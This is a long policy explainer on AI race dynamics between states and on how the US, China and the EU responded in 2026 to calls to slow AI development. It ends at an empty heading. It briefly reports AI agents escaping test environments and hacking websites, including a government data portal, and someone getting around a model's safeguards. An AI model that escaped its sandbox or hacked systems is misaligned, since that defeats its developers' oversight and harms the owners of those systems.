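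Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are growing more afraid of losing control. Much of their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. These show that experts and the public are worried, but they are weaker evidence of how a government would weigh that worry against losing to a rival.

More fear does not always slow a race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies, but its reasoning also applies to states. Higher risk makes the race shorter if stopping removes the danger. But if existing systems remain dangerous after everyone stops, the only reason to stop is to avoid the additional risk of going further. Raising the risk at every level then makes the race longer, because competitors who already expect disaster have less of a future to protect. A government that thought today's AI was likely to escape control might see little point in holding back.

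### How do states differ from companies?

States have an advantage over companies because fewer of them are at the frontier. Gan notes that cooperation is easier with few players and a large shared stake, and a pause between the United States and China would have both. In the race model described earlier, two teams are also usually safer than five. But others could join later. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most had far fewer resources than the leaders, but cheaper methods could eventually allow more of them to build dangerous systems, and the least cautious programme could then decide the outcome for everyone.

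States can also slow each other down in ways companies cannot. A government can ban chip exports to a rival, restrict foreign investment or refuse visas to the rival's researchers. This might let a leading country slow its own development without losing its lead, but it also makes the security dilemma worse because the rival sees a country trying to hold it back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify slowing competitors and avoiding limits on its own development as the two main aims of a state that races.

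Intelligence services have mixed effects. They can find out that a rival is not racing, which is reassuring, or steal its models, which reduces the reward for being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level cybersecurity scale on which experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025. Keeping out the most capable states would take level 5. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country seeking a decisive lead would lose it if a rival could steal the technology, and that a rival unable to steal it may attack the data centres before the project is complete.

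In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. Under their plan, "mutual assured AI malfunction", states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy some time but are unsure that it would be worth the risk. If data centres became hard to sabotage with software, states would have only missiles left, and a government might fire them because of a mistaken report. Better algorithms would also eventually let states build dangerous systems without large data centres that others could target.

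States can usually take a longer view than companies. The United States would survive losing a year of AI progress, while a frontier developer might not. But a state's leaders do not always plan that far ahead. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces a four-year election cycle, so a policy that helps the country over decades may hurt the party in power.

The military uses of AI make winning matter more to states than to companies. A company that loses the race may lose its customers and investors, while a state might fear for its independence. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". People who share this view speak of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate every other country. In the race model, competitors who think this way have high enmity.

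Katzke and Futerman explain that AI could give one country such an advantage only if it improved that country's military power so suddenly that others had no time to catch up or interfere, and also defeated nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. They suggest imagining AI progress as a series of levels, where a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. Even a very clever system would need factories to turn its designs into large numbers of drones or other weapons, and earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to change the military balance. If they are right, narrowly winning the race would bring less advantage, and narrowly losing it less danger, than many people assume.

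### Does it help to know how far a rival has got?

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities often take more risks. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) asked whether this also holds for states when luck helps decide who wins. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology and face the same trade-off between safety and performance. A state that is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *m* is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. If *d* is 0.1, the state in front wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6 and 95 percent when *m* is 30.

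Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting precautions does more to improve a state's chances. If states learn that one is far ahead, they compete less, but if they learn that they are nearly level, they cut their precautions sharply. In one example with very hostile states, open information is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6.

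Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with several historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles without showing them. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 publicly proved that the two countries were close, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not join in because they did not know how much progress it had made.

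These cases show that the effects are possible, but not how common they are, since the researchers chose them as illustrations. The missile case also fits the model imperfectly, because its main danger was a larger stock of weapons, while the model is about carelessness in development.

Each country can test the other's released AI models but not the ones that developers keep private. If AI systems take over AI research, a small lead could grow quickly and largely determine who wins. It might then be dangerous for the two countries to learn that they were level, unless an agreement kept them from acting on it.

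Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because neither can make itself safe alone and each one's caution partly benefits the other. Losing control of AI is a risk of this kind.

### Should democracies try to get there first?

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this view rests on four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who gets that control, and at least one other country is racing or will start to. An authoritarian government with that much power could end free elections and make its rule permanent. If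 all four assumptions are true, a democracy that held back would risk its citizens' freedom.

Supporters also argue that racing can make AI safer. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a large lead and then "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on alignment. This agrees with the race model. Researchers may also need the most capable models to learn how to control them. And if safe AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay would postpone those benefits. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to acquire AGI.

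In their reply, Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They then describe three dangers that would also follow, which a country would have to survive to win.

- Rivals would have good reason to stop the project by force. The country could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race against them. It could try to hide the project, but large data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
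- The country could lose control of a system that was able to defeat armies. Only very fast progress would give it a decisive lead, and fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could seize power, and a race meant to protect democracy might end it.

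Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea that a faster race would help safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They would probably learn less at each level of capability, even if better models make them more productive. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if a country is unwilling to stop when a model fails. Some problems, such as persuading a defeated rival not to go to war, are not technical, and faster computers do little to speed up diplomacy or legislation.

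Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races risks losing the race, starting a war or losing control of its AI. They explain how a war could start without anyone planning it. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Software is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength and expect to win. They are less sure that a government would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

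They also object that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on the leader to use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A lead makes greater caution possible, but a government that cares mainly about winning could use it to get further ahead.

These arguments are strongest against people who believe that the first country to build superintelligence could rule the world. They are weaker against a government that expects AI to bring economic growth and better weapons but not world domination, because such a government has less reason to fear a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American politicians in 2024 wanted a general technological advantage over China, which is different from a race to superintelligence. Showing that such a race is irrational does not show that the United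 States should stop seeking a general advantage.

The critics also don't settle what a country should do about a rival that is determined to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but argue that no country is certain to race and that racing makes others more likely to do so.

Some safety work avoids the dilemma. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison works best for methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable, because techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better weapon.

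### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting global dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his finding that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investments supports this story. In 2025 they added that governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers gave away many of their best models. Each of these would be unlikely if countries were in an all-out race.

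In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy in the AI race than in the nuclear arms race. They pointed out that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat came from American technology companies, which benefit from policies that favour rapid development. Some of the people involved probably believe what they say, but industries and armed services have exaggerated foreign threats before.

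Some evidence suggests that China is racing. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan for superintelligence in 2025 with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than a government programme, but most of the American effort also consists of company plans. A government that was racing would also have good reason not to say so. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that did not appear on most maps. China's public statements are therefore weaker evidence of its aims than its spending and chip use, which are harder to conceal.

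Even if there is no race yet, talk of one could start one. If American leaders say that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese leaders have reason to make sure the United States does not win. Their response would then seem to prove the Americans right.

A country can also refuse to slow down without racing to superintelligence. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that a joint slowdown would preserve America's lead, while China expects to gain from its faster expansion of electricity supply. On this view, a slowdown would limit China just as its position was improving, so China could refuse for ordinary economic reasons even if it had no plan to dominate anyone.

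## How have the United States, China and other governments answered calls to slow down?

Amodei published his three-step plan on Saturday 12 September 2026, and by Monday the American and Chinese governments had both dismissed the idea of a slowdown. Ten days later President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to start talking about the dangers of AI. They met again in November. So far they have agreed to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of major military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit how fast either country develops AI.

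### Washington's answer

Trump replied on Sunday that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government could set some guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On Monday he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it.

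Trump objected to slowing the whole AI industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong, but not to government power over AI companies. In the same post, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. In June his administration had used export controls to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks.

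Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium. He told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He did want "some guardrails", but thought the companies should take the lead, and he proposed one big meeting with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI developers should be accountable for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead of China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

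Others questioned the companies' motives. Vice President JD Vance said their begging for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Altman and Amodei to go ahead and slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said the companies could face huge product-liability claims if their models made a damaging cyberattack possible, so slowing down would protect them too.

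Sacks is right that no company needs permission to postpone its own training runs. But Altman had asked for the government's help with "international coordination," and a company cannot negotiate with China. Johnson's warning about losing the race is harder to answer, because Amodei's plan treated coordination with China as a separate step, and companies in democratic countries could start to slow down before China had agreed to anything.

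The refusal also made political sense. Data centre construction has accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors expected less demand for chips and building materials. Trump asked his followers not to "kill the Golden Goose". The midterms were also seven weeks away, and agreeing that AI was advancing dangerously fast would have supported the Democrats' charge that he had let it happen. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, was already comparing the situation to driving a dark road with the headlights off while Trump dozed.

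Congress could easily leave the matter to the companies. The House went into recess on 17 September and was not due back until after the election on 3 November. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for "decisive action" to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson set out concrete steps. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* explains that lawmakers disagree about which agency should regulate AI and how it could enforce the rules.

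### Beijing's answer

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on Monday 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of sound global rules for AI. He called instead for open and inclusive development that would benefit everyone.

State media were more direct. The experts Qi interviewed thought that the American executives who wanted to slow down and the American officials who refused both wanted to contain China and preserve US dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. A column in Global Times described Amodei's plan as part of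 a "cold war" playbook, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised a Washington Post report.

Someone who sees both a proposed slowdown and its rejection as attempts to contain China will struggle to believe that any American offer is sincere. But articles in state newspapers mainly show what the leadership wants the public to hear, and are weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believe about the technology or would accept in private talks.

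The Insider also presents an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, as part of the response. Chen, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published the article that weekend in a magazine under the country's internet regulator. He wrote that some countries used the language of national security to keep others away from advanced technology, and that AI had become a new arena of rivalry between great powers. He cited the limits on chip exports under Presidents Biden and Trump as examples. He probably finished the article before Amodei's essay came out, so it is better evidence of how Chinese leaders already saw the competition than of how they judged the plan.

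A slowdown would have been hard for China's leaders to defend at home. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Other measures show a larger gap, but a government that thinks its companies are about to catch up has little reason to stop them. China's leaders would also have had to explain why they were taking advice on restraint from the country blocking their access to chips.

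The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government has expressed concern about AI's threats to its political system, its ideology and the country's critical infrastructure, and that it updated its AI safety framework on the same day Guo spoke. The framework's safeguards are not meant to hold back companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. China's leaders can therefore tell their citizens that they take safety seriously without agreeing to slow AI development.

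### Why the same plan failed in both capitals

Amodei had proposed both pacing and tougher treatment of China. He urged the United States to strengthen its chip export controls and crack down on distillation. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

Anthropic has made a similar case in a paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they further restricted China's access to compute, disrupted distillation and adopted AI faster. In the other, they failed to build on their advantage and China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic fears a "neck-and-neck" race, and the race model described earlier supports that fear.

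For an American audience, the export controls were an answer to Johnson's warning, because American developers can take more time if Chinese developers cannot get enough chips. Many people in Congress and the administration already supported export controls, but nothing obliged them to accept the slowdown that the plan paired with them. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and the administration still opposed a slowdown.

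Export controls on chips made a mutual slowdown look much worse to China. If both countries slowed down equally and China also lost access to chips, China could expect to fall further behind, so a proposal for mutual restraint looks like a request to accept second place.

Trump said that a slowdown would help China, while Chinese commentators said that it would contain China, because they had different slowdowns in mind. If only the United States slowed down, China would gain. If both countries slowed down under tighter chip controls, the United States would probably keep or extend its lead. A joint slowdown with no new controls might have been easier for China to accept, but it would have lost Amodei some of his support in Washington. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

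### The September summit

The two governments had discussed AI before. Their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI also came up when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 21 September, days before Xi's return visit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges on AI during trade consultations.

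Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Their agreement on AI had two main parts, which the White House set out in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026):

- a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November
- a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents.

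The agreement between the United States and China to set up an AI safety channel does not limit model training, compute use or the release of new systems. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The White House calls these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry still wrote "AI" in its statement, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. When American officials say "SI", they therefore usually mean AI in general, not systems far beyond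 human ability.

The incident channel could still be useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, the United States would have to persuade China that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

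The channel's value depends on details the governments have not explained. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government can also pass on a warning only if the developer has noticed the problem and reported it.

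Military hotlines between the United States and China have not always worked when needed. China suspended one in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on better crisis communication. Either government could likewise cut off an AI channel to protest about something else.

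Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. That confidence makes it easier to discuss risks but also makes a limit on development less attractive to Trump, who wants to keep the lead. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### From Shenzhen to Miami

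Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could help each government recognise a dangerous model, and later help the two agree on which results should stop a release or a training run, though they would not directly slow anyone down.

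The new chip restrictions came six days after the speech, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Trump and Xi still met as planned on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. Trump told NBC they had agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also told the forum he opposed strong regulation meant to control superintelligence and would not allow it.

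Xi was more willing to talk about the dangers of AI. He told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had said something similar in Washington in September. Neither statement committed China to slowing AI development.

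Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and could reduce the risk that software starts a war by mistake. But it restricts only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could comply fully without their companies slowing AI development.

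Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His description of the military agreement is more precise than the public summary of Xi's remarks, which refers to human control in general terms. Without a published text, it is hard to know whether the two governments understand "major" or "involved" in the same way.

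Xi had reasons beyond AI safety to keep the talks friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If she is right, Xi's support for cooperation on AI may partly be meant to protect China's supply of chips. Talks held for such reasons could still be useful, but they could also end if the trade dispute gets worse.

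Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, during the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort in Miami. Trade is likely to take up much of their time, because they have not yet settled the promised tariff cuts and their trade truce expires in January. They could also define the minimum guardrails or say who will staff the incident channel. Neither step would amount to a slowdown, but either would start to put the promises of September and November into practice.

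### What can other countries do?

UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026) includes a headline from 22 September, two days before the Washington summit, reporting that world leaders had proposed establishing control over AI but that the United States and China had not joined them. A proposal without those two countries cannot limit most frontier developers directly. Their absence also shows how far apart governments have moved since November 2023, when both countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain.

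In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit and said that AI should be a public good for the whole world. The organisation is meant to share AI widely, especially with developing countries, and to coordinate rules for it. This fits Guo's call for open and inclusive development, but the aim is not to slow the frontier. The organisation might help to set safety standards, but its members would probably resist limits that left them dependent on today's AI leaders.

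In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither the United States nor China is offering a plan that countries wanting a slowdown could support.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have power over the supply of chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. If these three governments acted together, they could slow AI development everywhere. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands has so far restricted sales to China in line with American policy. All three would take a large risk, and lose valuable exports, if they restricted sales to American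 companies.

Access to customers is a less drastic form of influence. The European Union can require companies to test a model before selling it to the EU's 450 million people, and companies often prefer to build one product for every market. But such rules mainly affect release rather than what a developer does with a model internally. Governments that host foreign-owned data centres could ask for more, such as information about what customers are training there, though the owners might respond by building elsewhere.

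Smaller countries also have a direct interest in the incident channel. The United States and China now plan to warn each other, but the hacked data portal was Australian. Australia and others could ask for the same warnings, or set up a wider network that the United States and China could join later. Smaller countries can also pay for safety research and train independent evaluators, which would make a slowdown easier to check if the two leading countries ever agreed to one.

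### What could change these positions?

Public opinion in the United States favours more caution than the government has shown. MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 70 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. In October an AP-NORC survey asked more directly about the pace of development, and most adults said it was too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

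These polls do not show that most Americans would accept a slowdown if China carried on. People also worry about AI for different reasons, including jobs, their children's education, electricity bills and new data centres in their towns. A politician could respond to many of these worries without restricting frontier research. Opposition to data centres is the most likely to slow AI development unintentionally, because developers need them to train larger models. However, companies may be able to build where fewer people object.

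The Republicans suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, according to Global Times. That may give more influence to the Democrats, and Jeffries had promised that AI would be a high priority for them. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a law to limit the pace would need many Republican votes. Barack Obama wants every candidate for president in 2028 to have a plan for the risks of AI. The winner would take office in 2029, which may be too late if AI progresses as quickly as the companies expect.

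The Straits Times expects American policymakers to act only after an event forces them to, such as an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure or a bank, or a deception that disrupts an election. The Hugging Face attack did not prompt them to act, perhaps because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Trump continued to call the companies' warnings a "hoax".

But an accident might not lead to a slowdown. The case for restraint would be strong if an American system caused the damage by escaping its developer's control. If Chinese hackers caused it with a Chinese model, many Americans would conclude that their country needed a bigger lead, an argument Bessent already makes about cyberattacks. The response would depend heavily on whether investigators could establish what had gone wrong and whether the other government believed them.

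Scott Singer thinks the most important evidence for China may come from its own developers. In the interview with Leicht and Singer, he says Beijing's rejection probably reflects the current rivalry, not a permanent position, and may change as Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Chinese officials could dismiss an American warning as a trick to hold them back, but they would have less reason to distrust a result from a Chinese laboratory.

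This is plausible, especially if Chinese models are close to the frontier, since similar abilities may bring similar problems. But officials might also treat the discovery as a fault for one company to fix, or keep it secret to avoid embarrassment. They might also decide that studying the problem requires more capable models, as American developers have often argued.

Even if Chinese leaders became afraid of losing control, they would need to know that American leaders felt the same, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Trump's public statements give them little reason to think so. The new dialogue could help if the two governments exchanged test results as well as testing methods, because each could then see what had frightened the other. Bessent has so far spoken only of best practices, which both sides can share without admitting that any of their models is dangerous.

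## What powers do governments have over AI development at home, and how have they used them?

A government can slow AI companies on its own territory without a foreign partner, and it would need the power to do so before it could keep its side of an international agreement. Slowing them takes legal authority, knowledge of what happens inside the companies, staff who can interpret it, and the speed to act before the next model is ready.

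The US government has limited power to stop dangerous AI development and limited information about it. Congress has never passed a law for stopping a dangerous training run, so officials rely on powers created for other purposes, chiefly export control. They also learn about accidents mostly from the companies. Hugging Face announced in July that someone had broken into its systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could say who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Published reports can also be incomplete. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

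The Commerce Department has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of its parent agency had to fill in. Slow rulemaking is also a problem. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks this autumn, less time than most agencies need to draft a rule.

### Restrictions on new models in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Agencies would have up to 30 days for the tests, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*.

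Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to compulsion and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered the Claude models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off all its customers.

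Officials apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow trick, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every model with that kind of weakness would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet block every such trick.

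The legal basis was shaky, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. The department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

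On 26 June the department let "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement it had imposed on both models 18 days earlier, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government.

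The same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got early access, and Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and hoped for a general release within weeks. It did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default.

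Both interventions slowed release, but only for weeks, and neither stopped a company from training its next model. The order to Anthropic applied a rule about exports, but it may have slowed some research as a side effect, because it kept foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for slightly longer.

The government acted fast because it dealt with one company at a time and published no criteria. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration before he joined OpenAI, complained that the system was informal and lacked consistent rules. Without published criteria, a company cannot know in advance what would get its model blocked, so it has little reason to change how it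 trains the model. Anthropic said it would support an act of Congress that let officials block unsafe releases, provided they had to use that power openly and on technical grounds.

### A reported request to pause research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government before telling the public.

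On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA's request reportedly concerned research, which the June restrictions had not restricted. But it covered only one use of the models, so both companies could have granted it in full while making their models more capable at everything else. The NSA was also unusually well placed, because the companies volunteered what they knew and the agency employs many of the people best able to judge that information. An agency that wanted to slow research on recursive self-improvement would have neither advantage.

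The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She favours careful disclosure but warns that such discoveries may not stay within one country or a few companies. If someone else is about to find the same weakness, a pause mainly delays the repair.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has the kind of statute that the United States lacks, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act's heaviest duties fall on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which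 the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, according to Reuters. That would be about five months after the first disclosure. The US Commerce Department acted far faster in June, but Anthropic had much less chance to argue its case.

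These investigations may also test how far the AI Act reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think this puts the escapes beyond the Commission's powers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape from a sealed test counts as such testing.

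So far the EU's powers have not visibly slowed AI development. If the Commission did bar a model, Europeans would lose access to it while the developer kept training in California. A company might still build more carefully to avoid losing European customers, and a fine based on worldwide turnover would hurt even if Europe were a small part of its business. But the law does not limit how quickly a developer may follow one model with another.

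### Local votes against data centres

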